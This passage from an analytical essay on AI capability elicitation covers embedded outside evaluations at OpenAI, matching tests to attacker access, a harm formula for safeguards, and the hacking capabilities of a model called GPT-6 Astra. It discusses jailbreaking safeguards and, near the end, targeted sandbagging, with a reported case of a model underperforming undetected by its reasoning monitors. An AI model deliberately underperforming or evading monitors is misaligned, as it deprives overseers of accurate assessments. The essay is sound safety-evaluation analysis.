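None of the four descriptions, as thezvi quotes them, states whether the evaluators may fine-tune a model. Apollo and Transluce will receive the "tools and compute" they need for independent testing, which may or may not include training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists Apollo's access in more detail: code, datasets, the model's reasoning and rewards from reinforcement learning, and the ability to query checkpoints. METR may design its own elicitation experiments, but only within the agreed access. Sampling from a checkpoint counts as black-box access under Charnock and colleagues' definitions.

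Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), seems to have the deepest access to the models themselves. Its work may be close to white-box testing, which no outsider had tried on a closed model as of January. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, so this project resembles an independent audit less than the others do.

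The four projects mostly concern how models behave, or how well OpenAI would detect bad behaviour. Records of past training are often more useful for those questions than fine-tuning, which reveals little about how a model would have behaved without it. The lack of any stated right to fine-tune is not a serious flaw in these assessments, but it makes them unlikely to produce a new estimate of the capability ceiling, even though the evaluators will see far more of OpenAI than METR did when it tested GPT-4.

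### Whether OpenAI kept its September promise

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reports that many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff it has not approved. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former contact for the Hugging Face investigators and one of three safety researchers it had fired, called the September statement an "awkward overpromise".

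OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and can use a process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said evaluators were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

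The evaluators have more access and more time than outsiders usually get. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, and thezvi gives six weeks for Transluce, with a second assessment of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. But unlike employees, the evaluators are limited to a list of approved colleagues, and OpenAI noted that METR's project was less extensive than METR had proposed. METR had written in October that independent experiments would ideally come with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The critics are right that the November terms are not "employee-like" in any ordinary sense, even if OpenAI adds to them later.

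The terms on publication are better than the terms on access. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether Apollo found no problem or couldn't investigate the question.

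In early December one of the evaluators, Apollo, joined the disagreement. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly accused OpenAI of not giving the access it had promised, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the evaluation's entire scope as one part of a model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented what was only the initial access. Chen said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks.

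Neither man publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell how much of the dispute is about a firm limit and how much about the pace of negotiation. The scope of its access strongly affects what Apollo can conclude. For example, Apollo has to assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and records from a single stage of training would not be enough to check that. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

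## Using both measurements in a risk assessment

Even an evaluator with full access to a model can choose the wrong test, because the risk depends on what the model's users, or people who steal it, could do with it. Some of them can only send prompts and must get past the safeguards, while others can retrain the model and remove its refusals. A developer therefore needs to match each measurement to the access these people will have.

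### Matching the test to the access

| Situation | What an attacker can do | Relevant test | Assumption that could make the result misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only API, secure weights | Send prompts and try to get past the safeguards | Prompt a helpful-only model with the best available tools, and time skilled testers as they try to get past the safeguards | Nobody will find or share a much better method than the testers used |
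| API with hosted fine-tuning | Also train the model on the developer's servers | Measure how often harmful training jobs get past the checks, then test the resulting models behind the remaining filters | The checks will work as well on new kinds of training data |
| Released weights | Train and run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring | Fine-tune the model on the dangerous task with a large, stated budget | Outsiders will never have better methods, better data or more money |
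| Stolen weights | The same as with released weights, but only for the thief and anyone the thief shares them with | The same fine-tuning test, with a separate estimate of how likely theft is | The thief is no more skilled than the evaluator, and the weights are as secure as the developer believes |

The test for a prompt-only API uses a helpful-only model because a perfect jailbreak would give a user roughly what that model gives. The time testers need to find such a jailbreak indicates how many users will find one.

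A company that sells API access usually has to consider theft as well, since it keeps the weights on its servers. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out that a company may also keep versions for research that have no safeguards. Someone who stole one of those versions would not need to train it to stop refusing requests.

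### A decision with three scores

In an invented example, a developer has a suite of 100 tasks that represent a dangerous activity, and experts judge that a model is dangerous if it can complete 50% of them. The evaluators get three scores for a new model:

- 5% through the ordinary interface, with safeguards
- 35% with a helpful-only version and the best available tools
- 60% after fine-tuning on similar tasks

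If customers can only send prompts and the weights are secure, the 35% matters most. A user who defeats every safeguard should get no more than that, provided the evaluators were at least as good at prompting as the user. The developer can probably release the model, with the safeguards as extra protection.

The main worry is that somebody will find prompts or tools that raise the score from 35% to 50%. The fine-tuning result gives some idea of how likely this is. If fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to reach 60%, a good prompt might bring out the same ability, but this is much less likely if fine-tuning took a hundred thousand examples.

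With hosted fine-tuning, a customer might reach 60%. The decision then depends on how hard it is to get a harmful training job past the checks and harmful answers past the filters. If a tester does both in an afternoon, the developer should not offer fine-tuning on this model. If 20 experts try for several months and fail, the developer could reasonably offer fine-tuning to customers whose identity it has checked, and monitor how they use the fine-tuned models.

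The developer should not release the weights, because outsiders could then do the same training without any checks. Even if the cost of training put most attackers off, one group could pay for it and publish the result for everybody else. The margin of error in the 60% figure is a poor argument for release. With 100 tasks, it is about 10 points either way, so the true figure could just as easily be close to 70% as to 50%.

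The 60% also determines how well the developer needs to protect the weights. The developer can sell access to the model as a fairly safe product, but it has to guard the weights as if the model were dangerous. Cancelling the release would not remove this problem, since a thief can still take the weights of an unreleased model.

In this example, the difficulty of getting past the safeguards hardly affects the decision about a prompt-only API, because the helpful-only model is below the threshold. If it had scored 55% instead of 35%, only the safeguards would keep users from getting dangerous help. If testers got past them in 10 minutes, the developer should hold the model back, but if they needed hundreds of hours, a release might be acceptable. The developer would still have to decide how many hours are enough.

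### From hours to expected harm

The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper answers this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. The developer adds up the harm it expects in a year with and without the AI assistant, and treats the safeguards as something that wastes an attacker's time. For each situation, the expected yearly harm is

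*R* = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of people who attempt the harmful project each year and *D* is the average damage if one succeeds. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time these people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*. Experts estimate *a*, *D*, *f* and the chance of success without an assistant. They also use capability test results to estimate the chance of success with a helpful-only assistant.

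The tests of the safeguards supply the last piece, *E*(*r*), which is the time that a user needs to get *r* harmful requests past the safeguards. If a user of the helpful-only model makes *Q* requests a day, then

*p*with safeguards(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*helpful-only(*r*/*Q*)

Progress that would have taken a user *r*/*Q* days now takes *E*(*r*) days longer. The model's contribution to risk is the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant.

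The next table uses invented numbers. There are 20 attempts a year, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. Each attacker needs one answer a day. Half of the attackers give up after 100 days and half after 300.

| Situation | Chance of success after 100 days | Chance of success after 300 days | Expected successes a year | Yearly harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.2 | None |
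| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 6% | 0.8 | $600 million |
| Safeguards cost one extra day per request | 1% | 3% | 0.4 | $200 million |
| Safeguards cost three extra days per request | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.2 | None |

If the developer accepts at most $300 million of added harm a year, safeguards that add one day to each of an attacker's requests are good enough. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the added time falls to almost nothing, and the added harm rises towards $600 million until the developer fixes the weakness. If safeguards add more than three days per request, the formula gives a negative number, which means zero added harm because an attacker would stop using the assistant.

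The calculation requires both measurements because the capability tests determine the row without safeguards, and the elicitation difficulty determines how far the safeguards reduce the harm. Clymer and colleagues use a helpful-only model for the capability part, a suitable choice for a prompt-only API. If customers could also fine-tune the model, the developer would have to estimate the chances of success again with a fine-tuned version.

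Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but think a developer can make all of them cautious. They assume, for example, that the assistant affects the risk only by saving time, that the number of attempts is fixed, and that attackers send the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. They call the result a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". If the experts' estimate of the number of attempts is off by a factor of ten, so is the estimated harm. But the conclusion that one extra day per request removes two thirds of the added harm would still hold, because the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out of that comparison. The method is therefore more useful for comparing safeguards than for showing that a model is safe.

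It also works badly for harms that take only a few requests. If an attacker needs three answers, safeguards that add a day to each request delay them by only three days.

### Testing with better tools than the attackers have

The calculation is cautious only if the evaluators do at least as well as real attackers. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can rule out misuse only if the evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators can gain an advantage from access that attackers don't have, such as a helpful-only model or permission to fine-tune. But if the weights leak or the developer publishes them, attackers are "on essentially the same footing".

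An evaluator with weak tools can greatly underestimate what a model can do. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Project Naptime later gave the same model new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Not every model has this much unused ability, and METR's extra work on GPT-4 added only 8 points. But a gain as large as Naptime's would take the invented model from 35% to well past the 50% threshold.

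This is a good reason to fine-tune a model even when customers will only be able to prompt it. If the invented model had reached only 40% after heavy fine-tuning, the developer could be much more confident that no prompt would get it to 50%, because fine-tuning usually matched or beat the best prompts in the unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues. Since the model reached 60%, the developer has to judge, with less certainty, how good the attackers' prompts will be.

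Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a well-resourced state with its own specialists. They also conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do, but they recognise that a misuse assessment only has to cover what people can get out of the model, which may be less than its full capabilities.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes between two estimates a developer may want to set an upper bound on, what a human attacker could achieve and what the model might do by itself. For the human attacker, the developer can use testers who are clearly more capable than the people they stand in for. The paper's example is 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who work alone. If someone publishes a better method, the contractors can read about it too, and the developer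 can repeat the test.

Repeating the test is of little use once the weights are public, because the developer can't withdraw them. Redwood Research also doubts that any test team could stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", which is roughly what a developer faces when it releases weights.

Estimating what the model might do by itself is harder, because it might perform badly on purpose during the test. Redwood Research thinks that prompting a helpful-only model is enough if the causes of poor performance affect many tasks. For example, if a model avoids harmful tasks in general, helpful-only training will probably remove the habit, as long as that training includes some dangerous tasks. But a model might deliberately underperform only on a few strategically important tasks that the training left out. The developer then has to show that this is unlikely, or fine-tune the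 model on the dangerous task.

When Redwood Research published this account, its author did not think models were capable of targeted sandbagging, so prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now reports that the model could underperform in evaluations undetected by the systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors in these tests, so the results are not evidence that it does this of its own accord. But a developer can no longer argue that such a model would be unable to sandbag, which makes task-specific fine-tuning more valuable than it was.

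The fine-tuning has to include the task being assessed, because fine-tuning on other tasks can leave targeted sandbagging in place, as it did with Oak in the auditing game.

### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should test models both with and without safeguards and report both results. Their four cases lead to different decisions:

| | The model reliably refuses harmful requests | The model often complies |
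|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Probably safe to offer through an API or as open weights | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Dangerous ability found without safeguards** | May be safe behind a restricted API. The weights should stay private, and fine-tuning needs highly reliable safeguards | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards are stronger |

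Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models with a set of chemistry questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the questions, but o1 complied with only 10–15% of the dangerous requests, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. If 60% is the highest acceptable score, o1 might be suitable for an API, while GPT-4o would first need stronger safeguards. A company that published only the question scores would make the two models look equally risky. Bowen and colleagues call this an illustration, and it is a rough one, because they used only 39 dangerous requests and had no access to versions without safeguards.

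Bowen and colleagues argue that measuring both a model's abilities and its safeguards helps people plan, even when one result could be enough to show that the model is safe. If a model has no dangerous abilities, it doesn't matter whether it refuses, and if its safeguards are strong enough, it may not matter what it could do without them. But the other result can still show, for instance, whether the safeguards will be ready when a later model needs them. This argument is convincing because circumstances change. A developer that relies entirely on its safeguards also needs to know the model's underlying ability before it can decide how well to protect the weights.

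The scheme can underestimate the risk of releasing a model's weights, however. The invented model scores 35% without safeguards and 5% with them, so it would fall in the top left cell, where releasing the weights is probably safe. But anybody with the weights could fine-tune it to score 60%. Bowen and colleagues write that a test without safeguards should ideally reflect the model's full abilities, but they define a model without safeguards mainly as one that doesn't refuse. They also suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 55% and 45%, might be safe as open-weight models under the 60% limit, although they had not fine-tuned either. A developer that plans to release weights should report the fine-tuned score as a third result, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

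Bowen and colleagues propose that when exact results would be dangerous to publish, companies should tell the public only whether a model crossed a threshold and give the details to a government body. That seems a sensible compromise if the public also learns which kind of test produced the result.

### What the companies' own rules require

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators should approximate everything the expected attacker could get from the model, using its strongest settings, the best available scaffolding and a version that almost never refuses. They should also match the test to the attacker's likely access, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". This wording neither requires nor rules out fine-tuning for a closed model.

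The framework sets no minimum hours or spending for elicitation. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on capability and commits to repeat the tests when methods improve. It also reopens the assessment if a significant change, such as offering fine-tuning or releasing the weights, means the old one no longer reasonably applies. But a footnote exempts most models fine-tuned from one that was below the High level, unless there is reason to expect a significant rise in capability. For the invented model, the jump from 35% to 60% would be such a reason, but the developer would know about it only if it had already tried the fine-tuning.

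OpenAI gave fine-tuning more prominence in an earlier version of the framework, noting that fine-tuning or other specialised improvements might better elicit a model's capabilities. When OpenAI released the new version in April 2025, its former safety researcher Steven Adler criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, according to Fortune (2025), though he was happy overall that the company had updated the framework.

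Adler's criticism is strongest where theft is a serious possibility. Under OpenAI's framework, the judgement that a model has reached the High level triggers both the safeguards for users and the stronger protection of the weights. If that judgement relies on prompting alone, the invented model stays below the threshold and gets weaker protection, although a thief could train it to 60%. A developer could reply that tests should reflect what users will actually meet, which is a reasonable argument about what to let customers do but fails for decisions about security. On this argument, if nobody outside the company can train the model, a score after fine-tuning describes a product that doesn't exist, and basing restrictions on it would deprive customers of useful features for little benefit.

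The rules may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

Google DeepMind distinguishes two kinds of safety case in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the abilities needed for serious harm. Once a model has those abilities, the developer needs to argue in a control case that its precautions will prevent misuse. The safety argument therefore has to rely on the difficulty of getting past the safeguards only if the model's capability ceiling is high enough for serious harm. If attackers could train the model, an inability case should include results from fine-tuning, because a score from prompting would not measure what they could make the model do.

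Bowen and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic mainly gave evidence that its models could not do dangerous tasks, using versions of Claude it called "low-refusal", while Google emphasised that its public models refused more often than before. They criticised Anthropic for not saying how often a "low-refusal" model still refuses. Anthropic later tested helpful-only and safety-trained versions of Claude Opus 4.6 from several stages of training, along with the final release candidate. These tests give the first two kinds of score in the invented example. For the third, Anthropic would have to fine-tune the model on the dangerous tasks, as it did in its 2024 tests of Claude 3.

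### One model with different limits for different users

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how much a model's ability can differ from what its users can get it to do. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its framework. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it gathered evidence and strengthened its safeguards. This was a cautious response to uncertainty about the most Astra could do, since waiting for proof would have left a possibly dangerous model under weaker controls.

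By September, OpenAI was convinced that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because some of the test material might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol.

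Most customers can't use these abilities. OpenAI notes that the published results are for Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives wider access for defensive security work, not for the default version. The default version refuses advanced hacking tasks, including writing code to show that a flaw can be exploited, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. At launch, only a small group of testers had access for advanced security work. A single score could not describe what each of these groups can get from the model.

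The default version's refusals still have to withstand attempts to get round them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% is a poor guide to how long a real user would need. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, eight attempts would give about an even chance of success. But according to the system card, OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters that customers face, and it wrote the fixed set of test prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. In another OpenAI test, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts, which is much closer to a measure of elicitation difficulty.

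OpenAI also encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts who can use them. A thief would not be limited to the default version's behaviour, so these precautions have to match Astra's underlying ability.

In November, the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for finding and exploiting security flaws, which it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only selected customers of Daybreak Red, a programme for authorised security work, could use it at first. The developer of such a product wants users to be able to use its full capability easily, so its safety depends mostly on choosing the right customers and protecting their accounts.

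### The cost of guessing too high or too low

A developer that underestimates a model may release something that helps people cause serious harm. Overestimating it can lead to unnecessary safeguards, which have their own drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security. Constantin reports that its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

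Restrictions that keep a model from defenders can also make people less safe. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. If OpenAI had kept the model from everyone because of its rating, those flaws might have gone unfixed for longer. Clymer and colleagues add that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf". If several models fail a test and then cause no trouble, developers and governments may take the next failure less seriously.

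Developers are not neutral judges of this balance. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of its models for defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so it has a financial reason to conclude that wider access is safe.

How cautious a developer needs to be depends heavily on whether it can reverse the decision to release a model. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse through an API is relatively low-stakes, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company can then withdraw the model. That option is less reassuring for very fast or catastrophic harms, but it is an advantage over releasing the weights, which the developer can't take back.

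Some invented figures show how large the advantage can be. Suppose that a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm if released as open weights, but only $1 billion through an API, because the developer would notice and withdraw it. Holding back a safe model costs $500 million in lost benefits. If the chance that the model is dangerous is *q*, releasing the weights is worthwhile only when

*q* × $10 billion < (1 − *q*) × $500 million

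so *q* must be below about 5%. For the API, the limit is about 33%. A developer could therefore reasonably offer a model through an API on evidence that would be much too weak to justify releasing its weights. If the invented model had scored 45% after fine-tuning, for instance, it would be below the 50% threshold in all four situations, but the margin would be uncomfortably thin for a release that nobody can undo.
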